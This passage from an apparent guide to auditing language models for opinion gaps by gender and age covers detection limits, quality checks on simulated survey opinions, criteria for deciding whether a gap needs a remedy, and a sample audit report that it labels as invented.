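The researchers also tested whether their method could detect bias by planting some in the data. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. An auditor who finds no gap should therefore report the smallest gap the audit could have detected. To claim that a gap is negligible, the auditor should set a limit in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. The researchers could do this for rankings of job applicants, but their estimates for borrowers and patients were too imprecise.

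An opinion audit can reuse the study's safeguards but not its figures, because the study is about how models treat people, uses names as the only signal and does not test age. The audit can add an artificial set of answers that is closer to men's than to women's by 0.05 and check that the analysis detects this gap. It can also split the women at random into two halves and measure the gap between them, which shows how large a gap chance alone can produce.

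### Quality checks for simulated opinions

Some faults in simulated opinions can be found without a large survey. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks and tests them on nine models. The models rated how harmful 160 claims would be to particular groups, on a six-point scale, while answering as a man, a woman or an average person.

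The first check is logical consistency. If a model rates a claim 2 when simulating men and 4 when simulating women, its rating for the average person should not be 5. A stricter version requires one fixed mixture of women and men to explain the average ratings across all the claims on a topic. The researchers tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. The average fell between women's and men's ratings on at least 80% of claims in only 12 combinations, and only 19 passed the stricter version. This check is most informative when the simulated women and men clearly differ. If their ratings are almost identical, a slight effect of the prompt's wording can push the average outside the range.

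The second check compares the simulated gap with common knowledge about where women and men agree or differ. They should agree that "a circle is round" is harmless and differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. Versions of GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate gender gaps on uncontroversial topics, while newer models tended to shrink them on divisive ones. In a small human sample, women rated the abortion claims about 1.8 points more harmful than men did, but GPT-5-mini produced almost no gap. Chen and colleagues found large exaggerations in recent models on other questions, so an auditor cannot assume which way a model will err.

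An earlier version of the paper, by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), included a third check of whether answers stay stable when a developer updates a model. Between two versions of GPT-3.5 released five months apart, the ratings of abortion claims changed significantly when the model answered as a man but not when it answered as a woman. The simulated gender gap therefore changed for reasons unrelated to public opinion, and an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

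A simulation can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. Training GPT-3.5 on people's ratings of 40 claims made its gender gaps match expectations on every topic tested, but made its averages less consistent on the simpler test. The checks are mainly useful for rejecting a bad method before paying for a survey.

### Deciding whether a gap is a fault

A developer who measures a gap still has to decide what to do about it. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between describing what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

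Equal scores for every group may be impossible. Suppose 30% of young people, 50% of middle-aged people and 60% of older people support a policy. A model that has one default for everyone and supports the policy 45% of the time is 15 points from both the young and the old, but only 5 points from the middle-aged. No single rate is equally far from all three groups.

Equal scores can also be undesirable. A developer could close a gap between 0.85 for men and 0.80 for women by making the model worse for men, which would help nobody. If one age group is more likely to hold a false belief about a medicine, a truthful model should match that group's answers less closely.

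A gap more clearly needs fixing when the model fails at something its developer says it can do, when the model deprives people of information or help, or when a different design would serve one group better with little disadvantage to others. A gap that merely reflects a defensible default may only need to be disclosed. The table applies these criteria to some typical findings.

| Finding | Response | Reason |
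|---|---|---|
| A survey tool reverses older women's views | Remedy | The tool is sold as representing them |
| An overview omits a position held by a quarter of women | Remedy | Adding it costs other readers little |
| Women get vaguer answers than men to the same question | Remedy | This is unequal treatment, whatever the model's opinions |
| Default opinions are slightly closer to men's on average | Disclose | No default matches everyone |
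| A true answer matches younger people's beliefs better | Keep the answer | Accuracy matters more than agreement |
| The gap is 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.03 | Disclose as inconclusive | The audit was too small |

Some of these judgements are disputable, and a developer could avoid work by labelling every gap a matter for disclosure. Setting the limits before seeing the results makes this harder. The limits should also account for how much the groups themselves differ.

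### A sample report

Everything in this report is invented, including the model, the survey and the results.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Without a profile in the prompt, Model X, version 3, is about equally close to the opinions of American women and men, and of younger and older adults |
| Human reference | 6,400 American adults surveyed in April 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 after weighting |
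| Questions | 40 yes-or-no questions on energy, family and technology, chosen before the test |
| Smallest gap reliably detectable on one question | 4 points by gender; 8 points for an interaction between gender and age (under 45, or 45 and over) |
| Model answers | 12 wordings of each question, 20 answers to each, options reversed in half; 9,600 requests |
| Refusals | 4% of requests, mostly on three questions about family life |
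| Limits set in advance | Half the average human gap (0.03 by gender, 0.05 by age), and 0.10 on any single question |
| Gender | Women 0.79, men 0.81; gap 0.02 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.028); average human gap 0.06 |
| Gender, adjusted for education, religion and party | Gap 0.03, still in men's favour; women's party affiliation had hidden part of it |
| Age | Under 35, 0.81; 55 and over, 0.78; gap 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04); average human gap 0.10 |
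| Party, for comparison | Democrats 0.82, Republicans 0.74; gap 0.08 (0.07 to 0.09); average human gap 0.38 |
| Gender and age together | The gender gap is 0.02 among both younger and older adults; difference 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) |
| Smallest group | 130 women aged 75 and over; raw score 0.74, partially pooled score 0.75 |
| Baseline | A default midway between women and men on every question would score 0.97 with each, so the model's distance from both groups is a larger problem than the gap between them |
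| Single questions | Gender gaps on 7 of 40 after Benjamini–Hochberg correction; the largest is on building nuclear plants, 0.30 (0.27 to 0.33), which accounts for over a third of the average gap |
| Checks on the audit | The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.05 as 0.048; the gap between random halves of the women was 0.003 |
| Needs a remedy | Nuclear plants: the model supports them in 90% of answers. It should present the main positions instead, and the auditor should then repeat the test |
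| Needs disclosure only | The average gaps by gender and age, which are within the limits before adjustment; the adjusted gender gap, which is at its limit |
| Not tested | Ordinary conversations, other languages, and whether the model treats women and men differently as users |
| Next audit | When the developer releases version 4, or by April 2027, with a new survey |
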